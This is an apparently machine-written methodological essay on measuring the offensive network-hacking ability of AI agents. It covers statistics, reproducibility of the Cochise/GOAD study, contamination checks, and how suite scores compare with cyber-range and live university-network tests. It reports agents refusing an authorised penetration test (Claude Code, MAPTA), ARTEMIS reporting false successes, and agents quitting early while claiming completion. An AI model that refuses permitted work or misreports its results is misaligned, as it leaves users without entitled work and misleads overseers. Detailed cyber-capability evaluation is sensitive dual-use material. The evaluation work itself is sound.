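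AISI has developed such a method for its own work, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The software can handle any amount of data but is meant especially for tests with few results, for example fewer than 20. It estimates the success rates on all tasks together and pulls each one towards the overall average, most strongly where there are few runs. With the earlier values of B and W and four runs per network, each network's estimate would lie roughly halfway between its own result and the average. If an agent succeeds in 72% of runs overall and in all four runs on one network, its estimated rate on that network is about 86%, which is more believable than 100%.

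Another comparison of methods, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that ignoring the grouping of results can produce false differences between models. On a test of agents, estimates from a HiBayES-type model changed less with the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that respects the groups. But these models require more choices and checking. The developers of evalstats, a toolkit for small evaluations, decided against Bayesian methods for now, although *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) acknowledges their appeal for small studies. An evaluator with one network and ten runs needs neither approach and can report a Wilson interval.

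### Comparing two agents on the same networks

An evaluator who compares two agents should test both on the same networks. A hard network then lowers both scores, and most of its effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. Suppose each agent makes four runs on each of ten networks, with B and W as before. The standard error of the difference is 0.13 if the agents work on different networks. It falls to 0.10, with no additional runs, if they share the networks and the correlation between their true success rates is 0.8.

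When two agents each run once per network, only the networks where their outcomes differ help show which agent is better. For example, suppose two agents each attempt 20 networks. Both succeed on six, both fail on four, only the first succeeds on eight, and only the second succeeds on two. Ten fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time, so the first agent's lead of 14 successes to 8 could still be luck.

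*GraSP* (2026), a paper on combining agents' skills, describes a bootstrap for such comparisons that draws runs first, then tasks within them, and scores both methods on the same draws. However, it had only three runs to draw from, and a bootstrap of three items understates the variance between them by a third on average. The paper also sensibly corrects for making six comparisons. If no real differences exist, six independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 26% chance of producing at least one false difference.

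### Deciding when to stop

For the original Cochise study, Happe and Cito stopped after run six, when two consecutive runs had produced no new compromised accounts or leads. They took the small number of runs as a sign that the results converge. This stopping rule is reasonable for finding out what kinds of things an agent does, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty in its success rate.

The six runs compromised an average of 1.8 accounts, but the agent's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.9 accounts per run (95% interval). Even a very successful run can apparently count towards stopping. According to the log timestamps, the last two runs were those numbered 3 and 5 in the published table. Run 3 compromised three accounts, as many as any other run, so under the stopping rule earlier runs must already have reached all three.

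The rule can also stop the runs while there is still something new to find. If each run has a 20% chance of finding something new, two runs in a row will find nothing new 64% of the time. Six runs have a 53% chance of missing an account that the agent compromises in one run out of ten.

Happe and Cito later compared five model configurations. They found that none needed more than six runs to meet the rule, and gave every configuration six. Equal numbers of runs matter because the count of different accounts can only grow with more runs, so a model with ten runs would have an unfair advantage over one with six.

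In their survey, Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model, based on the average in the papers they reviewed and not on a power calculation. Five runs are enough to notice that an agent behaves erratically and to collect logs worth reading, but too few to estimate a success rate well. An agent that succeeds in all five could have a true rate as low as 48%, and one that fails in all five could have a rate as high as 52%.

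The most harmful stopping rule is to continue until the result looks good. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and an evaluator makes up to three runs but stops at the first success. Half of the evaluations end after one run with a success rate of 100%, a quarter after two runs with 50%, an eighth after three runs with 33%, and the remaining eighth after three runs with 0%. The average reported rate is 67%, even though the evaluator includes every run.

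Repeated testing also makes false differences between agents more likely. If two agents are equally good and an evaluator applies a 5% test after each of five equal batches of runs, the chance of finding a difference at least once rises to about 14% in large samples. Evaluators may do this without realising it, for example when they see a disappointing result after ten runs, add ten more and then publish.

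The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance and record it. An evaluator who wants to stop early if the difference is obvious can plan an interim test. For example, an evaluator could plan 50 runs per agent and test after 25 and again at the end, each time at a threshold of 2.5%. This keeps the total chance of finding a false difference at or below 5%. Statisticians have also developed sequential tests, which allow a decision after every run, and confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops but are wider than ordinary intervals for the same number of runs. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026), an analysis of public agent benchmarks, cites work on both.

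## Letting others repeat the experiment

Another team can repeat the analysis of a study's published logs, make new runs on the same setup, or check whether the finding holds on a different network. Repeating the analysis requires little more than the files, whereas new runs require a working testbed and a model that is still available. The 2025 Cochise study is a good example because its researchers released almost everything they used. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report* (Happe and Cito, March 2026) explains how to rebuild the experiment. RCR stands for "Replicated Computational Results", but the report contains the original researchers' instructions and materials and does not describe an independent team's repetition.

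### Repeating the analysis

Happe and Cito released a log of every run, with a timestamped entry for each prompt, model reply, command and result, and the number of tokens used. They also released their analysis scripts in a container that works offline. One program replays a finished run on screen without sending any commands, so a student with an ordinary laptop can study the runs.

The scripts nearly reproduce the published figures. For the six runs with o1 and GPT-4o, the model fees printed in the replication report total $139.64, compared with $138.93 in the original study. The number of planning rounds matches in every run. The 0.5% difference in fees changes no conclusion, but it would be easier to explain if readers had the exact script used for the first table. Happe and Cito recommend downloading the latest version, which includes scripts they improved after the experiments.

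Logs can also clarify the written description. In the replication report's text, the planning model is "o1-preview-2024-12-17", but in the logs it is "o1-2024-12-17". The difference matters because o1-preview was a separate model, which OpenAI shut down in July 2025. The logs also show that the "two-hour" runs lasted between 104 and 122 minutes. A person stops Cochise by pressing a key, so a team repeating the study would do better to automate the time limit.

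Part of the analysis depends on human judgement. Happe and Cito counted faulty commands by hand, and the penetration testers who reviewed the runs could retry an attack or check a password on the testbed, which someone with only the logs cannot do. Happe and Cito therefore did well to publish their intermediate analysis with the raw logs, because a second expert needs more than totals to find the decisions they disagree with.

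### Rebuilding the network a year later

GOAD's maintainers keep adding weaknesses, so the replication report specifies the exact version of the installation scripts. A student who uses that version to repeat the runs in March 2027 would get the same accounts and settings, but the scripts also download software from other companies, and those downloads may no longer be available.

Happe and Cito had already had to remove a graphical database management tool from the installation because Microsoft no longer offered the download. They published the change, which disables two lines of a settings file. The agent works through text commands, so the missing tool probably made little difference. But the next package to disappear could contain a weakness that the agent had exploited in 2025. The student might then think the agent had become better or worse when the network had actually become easier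 or harder to attack.

Repeating the experiment requires a computer with at least 48 GB of memory. The five Windows machines use about 20 GB, the agent's Linux machine has another 16 GB, and the host computer needs some as well. Happe and Cito suggest about 64 GB, and their own computer had 192 GB.

Installation takes two to three hours, and Happe and Cito advise rebuilding the testbed after every run because the agent's actions can be destructive. The full study ran five model configurations six times each, so it needs 60 hours of running time. Reinstalling the network before every run would add 60 to 90 hours. Restoring a snapshot instead would save most of that time, but only for a few months.

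The snapshot stops being useful after 180 days, when GOAD's trial versions of Windows expire. Users must then enter a licence on each server or rebuild everything, according to the testbed's documentation, Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD*. A network built in March 2027 would expire in September. Because the trial versions expire, Happe and Cito also could not publish ready-made copies of the Windows machines, which would have spared the student the installation.

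Happe and Cito published a copy of the Linux machine, but it is version 2025.3, the third release of that year, so it can't be the exact machine used in the January 2025 runs. Some of its attack tools may behave differently. Happe and Cito also switched virtualisation programs from VirtualBox to VMware because VirtualBox was unstable, and they had to work out a setup step that the manufacturer had not documented.

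Other parts of the testbed are ageing too. Some of its servers run Windows Server 2016, and Microsoft's *Planning ahead for Windows Server 2016 end of support* gives 12 January 2027 as the end of extended support. Existing copies will still run, but the network will look less like one a company would keep. According to Orange Cyberdefense, one person maintains GOAD, doing about 80% of the work in his own time. The student should save every installer as soon as the first build works.

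The agent's instructions need the same care as the software. The published prompt gives the year as 2022, which could easily affect the agent's guesses at passwords that contain a date. It also gives a time limit of about five minutes for each command, although the limit in the original study is ten. The study describes a ban on guessing passwords against live accounts, but the published prompt allows it if the agent uses a short list of its own. The student should take the settings from the logs and the archived code, because a summary in a paper may describe a different version.

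### When the provider retires the model

Even with a perfect copy of the network, the student could not repeat the runs with o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of o1 that did the planning. OpenAI will shut down the matching version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice of that shutdown, although it promises at least six months for generally available models. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown, but a student is unlikely to be one of them.

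OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for GPT-4o, but a run with GPT-6 Luna is a new experiment. A provider could also redirect an old model's name to a newer model, and the student's script would then keep running but silently test a different agent. The harness should therefore record both the model name it requested and the one returned with each reply.

Models with downloadable weights stay available longer, and two of the five configurations used them: DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Happe and Cito ran Qwen3 on a rented computer and listed its graphics card, operating system, driver and serving software, so another team can come close to the same setup. They used DeepSeek-V3 through the developer's service, so a team that runs the weights elsewhere would change part of the setup.

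The materials to release depend on what others are meant to repeat.

| Aim | Materials to release | After a hosted model's retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis | Complete logs, analysis scripts, every scoring decision | Still possible |
| Make new runs on the same setup | Installation scripts and packages, machine images where licences allow, harness, prompts, exact model version and settings, limits, reset procedure, scorer | Impossible with that model, though others can use the setup to test a new one |
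| Check the finding on another network | A precise claim, scoring rules, and a prompt with its testbed-specific lines marked | Possible only for claims that do not depend on that model |

Nobody can now use new runs to check how many GOAD accounts o1 and GPT-4o compromised. Researchers can still use other models and networks to test broader claims, such as that agents waste many commands on bad syntax. But if a newer agent makes fewer errors on a different network, either change could be the reason. A team repeating the experiment should also run the new agent on GOAD, so that it changes one thing at a time.

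### What a log cannot answer

A program could test a new agent by feeding it the replies recorded in a published log, but this fails as soon as the agent sends a command that the first agent did not. If the first agent checked the router in Leeds and the second wants to check the one in York, the log contains no reply to that command. Even an identical command may need a different reply, because the second agent may have changed the network in the meantime.

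Replay can mislead even when the possible actions are few. In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) studied programs that choose the picture quality for each short piece of a streamed video. Engineers often test a new program by replaying download speeds recorded with an old one. But those speeds depend partly on the old program's choices. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so small, low-quality pieces may download more slowly than large ones would have. Ordinary replay predicted that an improved program would stall 1.34 times as often as a rival, but with real viewers it stalled 0.7 times as often.

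Alomar and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the hidden state of each connection from a trial that randomly assigned programs to viewers. The method would be hard to apply to network agents. A video program chooses among a few quality levels, whereas an agent can type almost any command, and few evaluators have logs from several randomly assigned agents.

An evaluator needs a running environment to find out what another agent would have done. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-executed the recorded commands of coding agents in fresh containers and compared every reply with the log, ignoring values such as timestamps. This rebuilt the original state in 70 of 94 runs. The containers had no network access, so fewer runs would probably replay correctly on routers with timers and neighbours. Once a run had replayed correctly,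 the researchers could let the agent continue from any point with new random choices and measure its chance of success.

The measurements also show that it is hard to tell from a log what caused a failure. Shen and colleagues tested 95 steps that language-model judges had marked as the agent's first mistake in a failed run. At 64 of them, the agent's chance of success did not fall. A human reader did not do clearly better, as the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten steps tested. Experts who read a network log should therefore treat their explanation of a failure as a hypothesis to test on the live testbed.

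*Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a method for rebuilding a lost environment from the log. Agents infer which files a coding project must have contained, replay the recorded commands, and repair the copy wherever its output differs from the log. A network rebuilt this way would reliably reproduce only what the first agent saw. If that agent never contacted the York router, the rebuilder would have to guess how to reconstruct it, and a later agent that contacted the router would be exploring that guess.

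### A fixed harness for comparing models

When each research group tests a new model with its own new harness, readers can't tell whether the model or the harness produced the result. Happe and Cito offer the 2026 version of Cochise as a reference harness, a simple program that stays the same while researchers swap the model inside it. They say it is a baseline and is not meant to be the best attacking agent. Its 630 lines are few enough to read in full, whereas the core code of three other attacking agents runs from 1,822 to 9,100 lines. The smallest of those, PentestGPT, is built around Anthropic's Claude Code and so cannot currently run other companies' models.

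A shared harness also produces logs in one format. Cochise labels each call to the model with its purpose, so researchers can compare, for example, how much two models spend on revising their plans. The harness runs on a different computer from the agent's commands, so the agent can't alter its own logs.

However, a plain harness may understate what a model can do. Dos Santos's specialised harness greatly raised coverage of attack techniques on GOAD, though partly because it was written for GOAD. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be should not rely on a reference harness alone, because a determined attacker would build a better one.

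A fixed harness is also not equally fair to every model. Cochise divides work between a planner and helpers without memory, which may help a small model that loses track of long tasks but do little for a stronger one. Happe and Cito cite earlier work in which additional structure improved smaller models, and they expect models to need less of it as they improve. The ranking of models could therefore change with a different harness.

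The most informative report would give each model's score with the reference harness and with the best harness the evaluator could build for it, and would state how much effort the second harness took. If the reference harness changes, at least one model should run on both versions. Evaluators can no longer run o1 on both the 2025 and 2026 versions of Cochise through OpenAI's standard service. They can still run GPT-4o, which the study also tested on its own, until 14 January 2027.

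### Openness and contamination

Publishing a testbed helps other researchers, but the answers may end up in the training data of future models. This can cause contamination, where a model has seen a test's content in training and can answer partly from memory. GOAD's documentation, public walkthroughs and source code all describe its weaknesses. The Cochise papers and logs also contain working attacks and some of the passwords the agent recovered.

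One way to detect contamination is to search the logs for information that the agent used before discovering it, as Happe and Cito did for the 2025 study without finding any. A program can do part of this search. For every secret x, such as a password or the name of a hidden server, it records the step u(x) at which the agent first used x and the step r(x) at which x first appeared in the instructions or a reply, with r(x) = ∞ if it never appeared. It then flags every case where:

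u(x) < r(x)

A person has to check the flagged cases, because an agent can guess a weak password without having memorized it. The search also misses knowledge that leaves no such trace. For example, an agent that remembers which of GOAD's five servers is easiest to attack may start there and discover everything else in the proper order.

Changing the testbed gives stronger evidence. If the evaluator replaces a hard-to-guess published password and the agent still tries the old one, the agent probably remembers it. The evaluator can also randomly rename every machine, user and address before each build. Suppose an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 runs on the original network and 6 of 20 on the renamed one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 1% of the time, so memory would be a likely explanation. The evaluator must first run a known-good script on the renamed network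 to check that the renaming didn't break anything.

A model may recognise a network despite new names if the same kind of server still has the same weakness. Moving the weaknesses would prevent this, but it would also create a different test, whose scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

Evaluators can also place a hidden marker, a long random string, in every file they publish. Model developers can then search their training data for the marker and leave out the files that contain it. Later, an evaluator can give a model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. Because the string is too long to guess, a correct answer shows that the model was trained on at least one marked file. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the model has not seen the material, since models do not memorise everything and people who write their own walkthroughs rarely copy the marker.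 Evaluators should put the marker in documents and logs but keep it off the machines that the agent explores, where it would reveal that the network is a test.

A private range avoids most of these problems because its solutions never become public. But testing a hosted model sends the network's replies to the provider, so the evaluator needs an assurance that the provider will not train on them. The larger drawback is that outsiders have to trust the results, because they cannot check the range for a scorer that counts failed attacks as successes, a planted weakness that is too obvious, or a task that no agent could complete.

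An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting a few independent reviewers inspect the range under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files before testing and release the files themselves once the range is too easy to be useful. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that the files had not changed. The delayed release does not help readers who need to judge the result now, but it lets later researchers find mistakes.

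### A proposed common format

Another obstacle for network researchers who publish their tests is that projects use incompatible task formats, checks and scores. Du (2026) complains of this in slides from July, *From Fragmented Benchmarks to an Interoperable Format for Evaluating Network LLM Agents*. Du and colleagues propose a remedy in *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

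The proposal stores each task as a file with five parts: the instruction, the network layout, the routers' starting settings, one or more known solutions, and automated tests. Importing an existing task requires only the instruction, layout and tests, which should make older collections easier to convert. The draft's own collection has 40 tasks on routing, traffic priorities and security.

The draft also defines four actions for the agent: asking for the layout, reading a router's settings, changing them, and running a read-only command. Unlike NetConfArena, it has no separate action for waiting. The main score is the share of tests that the finished network passes, and comparisons with the known solutions are used only to diagnose failures. Evaluators can run ordinary automation scripts on the same tasks as a baseline.

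If an agent passes every test with an unfamiliar set of commands, the framework adds those commands to the known solutions. This sensibly avoids penalising unusual repairs, but the draft's example shows that the tests need equal care. One of its two solutions sends traffic to the neighbouring router's address, and the other sends it through a particular port. The printed test requires the neighbour's address, so the second solution would probably fail a test it is supposed to have passed.

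A shared task file would not by itself make two results comparable. The file in the example has no separate field for the exact router software, the limits on a run or the number of runs. Two laboratories could also use identical task files and get very different run times and token counts because their agents have different tools. Du reports that, on four tasks, a harness with higher-level actions and reusable instructions cut the time by 47% and the tokens by 81% compared with direct access to the emulator.

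The draft is a proposal, not a standard. It expires on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and according to its front page, others should cite it only as work in progress. Cui and colleagues have left the rules for submitting tasks and numbering versions of the collection to a later revision. They will need the version numbers soon, because each added solution can change the diagnostic score an agent receives for the same work.

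## How scores on task suites compare with results on realistic and live networks

Task suites are cheaper to run and easier to share than whole networks, so it is useful to know how well suite scores predict success on a network. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that suites usually separate strong agents from much weaker ones. But agents with nearly equal suite scores can perform very differently on a network, and the success rate on separate tasks is a poor predictor of the success rate on a complete attack or repair. Most direct comparisons between suites and networks come from security testing.

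### The same models on tasks and on a range

AISI tests models on a suite of separate hacking tasks and on its cyber ranges. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with older closed ones. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from beginner to expert level. On The Last Ones, one of the cyber ranges, most of the averages came from ten runs.

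Task scores alone would have led to overestimates of how well GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did on the range. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks at every level of difficulty, but it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the task results because it has few ranges and many tasks. This makes the exact size of the gap doubtful, but its direction is more believable because both models dropped and AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its other ranges. AISI also made no special effort to adapt its setup to the open-weight models, which may have held them back more in long runs than in short tasks.

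A range can also show differences between models that perform similarly on a task suite. The trade publication UC Today described Claude Mythos Preview's April results on AISI's standalone tasks as broadly comparable to those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 at several levels of difficulty. However, only Mythos Preview finished AISI's range The Last Ones.

By May, the suite no longer had tasks hard enough to rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI removed a token limit. The range provided only weak evidence for ranking them, with the newer Mythos Preview finishing in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three.

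A zero score on a task suite can also be misleading, because the model may still succeed on a simulated network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) covers a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 produced no full exploits in 41 separate tasks, while the leading US models produced them in 20. Yet TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed the range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The range is deliberately vulnerable, so an agent can apparently complete it without the skill those 41 tasks required. A suite can predict results on a network only if both require the same skills.

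### Separate challenges, scenarios and real software

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports three kinds of test on the same two OpenAI models. The first consists of short, well-defined challenges. The second consists of ten scenarios that each require a multi-stage attack. The third uses current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
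|---|---|---|
| Separate challenges: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Separate challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Separate challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra scored higher on every line, although only just on evading detection. Its lead was six points on separate network attacks but 32 points on the scenarios. A reader who saw only the first line might have concluded that the newer model was a minor improvement and that both could attack a network almost without fail.

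Part of this is a ceiling effect, because a model that already succeeds 94% of the time has little room to improve. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, allow a fairer comparison where neither model is close to 0% or 100%. Astra's odds were about 3.9 times Sol's on the scenarios and 3.5 times Sol's on real software, so the gap between the models was similar on the two harder tests.

The results on real software also show how difficult it is to predict what an agent will find hard. Irregular had grouped the 226 challenges by expected difficulty, but Sol solved 14% of those labelled easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges (39%) than of the medium ones (30%). Expected difficulty clearly matched the results only in the top group, where neither model solved any challenges.

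Irregular concluded from these results that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model did compromise a hardened browser and then ran commands on the computer running it. The targets and the amount of expert involvement differed, so both accounts can be right. But a score of zero on an automated suite is weak evidence that a model can't do something.

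### Old flaws and recent ones

Using newer tasks can lower a suite score, even without testing on a whole network. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

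OpenAI reports that Astra did much better than Sol on the new version, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. The noze commentary *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score as 39.0% and treats the gap from 100% as a measure of how much the recency of the flaws matters. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of recency, because the score may have dropped both because Astra couldn't rely on memory of published attacks and because the 20 new flaws may be harder to exploit. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of arbitrary code execution, the most complete kind of success. A benchmark that gives credit for lesser successes would produce higher scores for the same work.

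Testing an older model could help separate these causes. If its training data ended before either set of flaws became public, memorization can't explain any difference between its two scores, so the difference must come from difficulty or scoring. Whatever the cause, the perfect score did not carry over to new flaws in a similar kind of task, so there is no reason to expect it to carry over to a company's network.

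### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to compare agents with professionals on a large live network. It used the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks, five of them reachable only through the university's private connection. Ten professionals, each paid $2,000, worked for up to ten hours. The researchers also tested six existing agents and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor starts helper agents and a separate module checks their findings. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first ten.

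The researchers took more precautions than a test on a closed range needs. One of them watched every agent's session and could stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the participants faced weaker defences than a real intruder would.

Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for technical complexity:

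complexity = D + E if the participant exploited the flaw

complexity = D − 0.2E if the participant only confirmed it

D is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and E is the difficulty of exploiting it. The rule rewards skill, but the harder a flaw is to exploit, the more a tester loses by confirming it without exploiting it. On a live network that people depend on, stopping at confirmation may be the responsible choice.

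Some of the agents also have scores on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, so the study allows a small comparison between results on a task suite and results on a live network. The numbers of valid findings come from the published totals and percentages.

| Participant | Cybench | Valid findings | Score on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several models | Not tested | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
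| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | Not tested | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |
| Ten professionals | Not tested | 3 to 13 each | 25.4 to 111.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. Its ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring rule, since it also came second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. The professional who came first had done a good deal of reconnaissance before receiving the study's equipment, which may have helped.

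ARTEMIS and the simpler harness CyAgent, both running GPT-5, scored almost the same on Cybench, with percentages that fit 18 and 17 successes out of 37 tasks. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent. Lin and colleagues argue that their harness adds no knowledge of security but helps the model plan and keep working, and that this help matters little for a puzzle on a single machine. The logs support this explanation, because CyAgent declared itself finished in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes, with most of the network still unexplored.

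The effect of the model is less clear. In CyAgent, GPT-5 scored 11 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but slightly lower on the network. Each model found four valid flaws in a single run, so luck could easily explain the reversal. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to model strength. But the better version had a team of supervisor models and also used Sonnet 4 for its helpers, so we can't tell from the study which of these made the difference.

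Three of the existing agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled at an early stage. A zero from a refusal does not measure skill, particularly since the same underlying models did not refuse when ARTEMIS used them.

### What the live test added

Five of the 11 findings from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were false, as were two of the 11 from the other version. The professionals submitted 71 findings in total, of which two were false. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server returned a code that normally means success, although it had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. Competition tasks seldom reveal this tendency to report false findings, because an agent has to produce a hidden string to prove that it succeeded.

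The type of interface also affected which flaws were found. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control system they operated through a web page. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, reported minor problems with the same system and moved on. All the professionals gave up on an old server because modern browsers would not connect to it, but both versions of ARTEMIS exploited it.

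Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. With enough hints it found all four, so its main difficulty was noticing where to look. Agents don't face this difficulty in a task suite where they are told which machine has a flaw.

ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour, but almost half of its findings were false, and somebody has to check them. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the average American penetration tester's salary of roughly $60 an hour. Neither version's cost includes pay for the people who watched the agents.

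### AISI's search of its own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a second authorised test. Over two weeks, the institute's staff used several models to look for mistakes in the settings of a staging version of its research platform, which had the same defences as the real platform but no real users or data. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's work.

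The staff compared three ways of using a model: asking it to review the source code, letting it explore the system by itself as an agent, and having a security researcher approve each of the agent's actions. The source code review took the least preparation and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of these turned out to be minor, impossible to exploit or deliberate design choices. The most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method used the most human time. The other two methods both led to an attack that combined five steps and gave an ordinary user access to other users' data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

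AISI thinks a routine review was unlikely to find the path, and it notes that its ranges test similar chains of steps. This single case gives some support for the ranges. One basic commercial alarm system detected none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. A suite without monitoring can't measure whether agents' activity would be detected.

AISI's comparison of the models is too general to set against their suite scores. AISI says that all of them found something worth fixing, that they had different strengths and that the most capable ones combined several flaws, but it gives no ranking or scores. This was probably enough for an institute trying to secure its own platform, but it doesn't show whether the models with the best task scores also did best here.

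### Agents that help run production networks

The best-known agents in daily use in network operations advise people and leave the repair to them. BiAn, Alibaba Cloud's system, reads the alerts from an incident and ranks up to about six suspect devices. In *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replayed the alerts from 357 past incidents ten times, and BiAn ranked the faulty device first in 95.5% of incidents. Replay is a fair test here because BiAn only reads the alerts and could not have changed them.

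BiAn's accuracy was only about nine percentage points higher than that of an existing program that simply picks the device with the most alerts as the faulty one, which was right 86.3% of the time. The test also covered few of Alibaba's incidents. Its operators handle about 200 in a typical week, or roughly 15,000 over the 17 months that the sample spans, and the 357 cases are about 2% of these. The researchers chose cases in which the operators had agreed on the faulty device, so the sample leaves out incidents that nobody managed to explain, and BiAn might do worse on those.

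Alibaba also measured BiAn in use for ten months. While the operators on duty handled each incident, a second operator investigated it with BiAn's help. On average, the assisted operators found the cause in 20.5% less time than the unaided ones, and in 55.2% less time for high-risk incidents. The trial compared different people with similar experience, because someone who investigated the same incident twice would remember the answer. Alibaba's own staff ran the trial and knew who had help, so an outside measurement would be more convincing.

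BiAn's accuracy on replayed incidents was lowest for the high-risk ones, at under 90%, but in live use it saved the most time on those incidents. Complicated incidents take people much longer to investigate, while BiAn still answers in about 30 seconds, and even a wrong first guess can narrow the search. A manager who used the replay scores to decide where to deploy BiAn would have excluded the incidents where it helped most.

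Other companies have published less comparable figures. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs*, report that Meta's Confucius had been running for two years and supported more than 60 applications. These figures are good evidence that engineers find Confucius useful, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. Jiang and Liu, in *LogPilot*, describe a system that diagnoses alerts from online services on the Volcano Engine cloud for about seven cents each. They report a 55% improvement over earlier methods in locating the exact cause, again measured by the system's developers.

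None of these results shows how well an agent would repair a network by itself. Asadli and colleagues say that safety concerns still limit the use of language models in production networks, because a wrong answer can cause a major outage. Their suite of broken configurations tests repair, which BiAn leaves to people, so a good score on either the suite or BiAn's task is only indirect evidence about the other.

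### Why a live test is usually a case study

The university's IT staff fixed every flaw found in the ARTEMIS study before publication. They had to protect the people who used those machines, but nobody can now test a newer agent on the network as it was. Timing the repairs is also difficult within a single study, because fixing a flaw as soon as the first participant reports it prevents later participants from finding it, while waiting leaves real users exposed.

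A network also changes for reasons unrelated to the test. Alibaba's engineers could not reuse all of their old incident records when they decided to give BiAn information about the network's layout and the order of events. The earlier logs lacked this information, so the engineers had to wait for new incidents.

The least visible problem is that nobody knows how many flaws a live network contains. The ten professionals found 49 different ones. Most of them found the same two, while most of the others turned up in only one or two people's reports. When searchers rarely find the same thing, there is probably much more to find. Ecologists use this idea to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. One common estimate is:

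total ≥ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of different flaws found, f₁ the number that only one person found and f₂ the number that exactly two people found. The professionals made 69 valid reports, according to the published totals. If eight people reported one of the two common flaws, six reported the other, and no more than two people reported any other flaw, then one person found each of 39 flaws and two people found each of another eight. The formula then gives a rough estimate of 49 + 39²/16, or about 144 flaws.

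The exact number is unreliable, because a few more overlapping findings would have changed it a lot. But it suggests that the ten professionals together may have found only about a third of the flaws.

Some of these problems have a partial solution. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of such environments that others can run. AISI is in a better position than the university because its platform is defined in code, so AISI could probably rebuild the version from before the repairs and have new models look for the same flaws.

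### Why the rankings differ

The simplest explanation for lower scores on networks is that the attacks take more steps. If an attack needs n steps in a row and an agent completes each with probability q, it completes the whole attack with probability qⁿ. In Irregular's tests, Sol succeeded in 94% of the separate network attacks and 27% of the scenarios, which is the rate expected for a chain of 21 steps at 94% each. Astra's 59% on the scenarios would require 97.5% per step over the same 21 steps. An agent with that success rate could plausibly get a perfect score on the separate attacks if Irregular made no more than about a hundred attempts. Small differences on easy tasks can therefore become large differences on a network.

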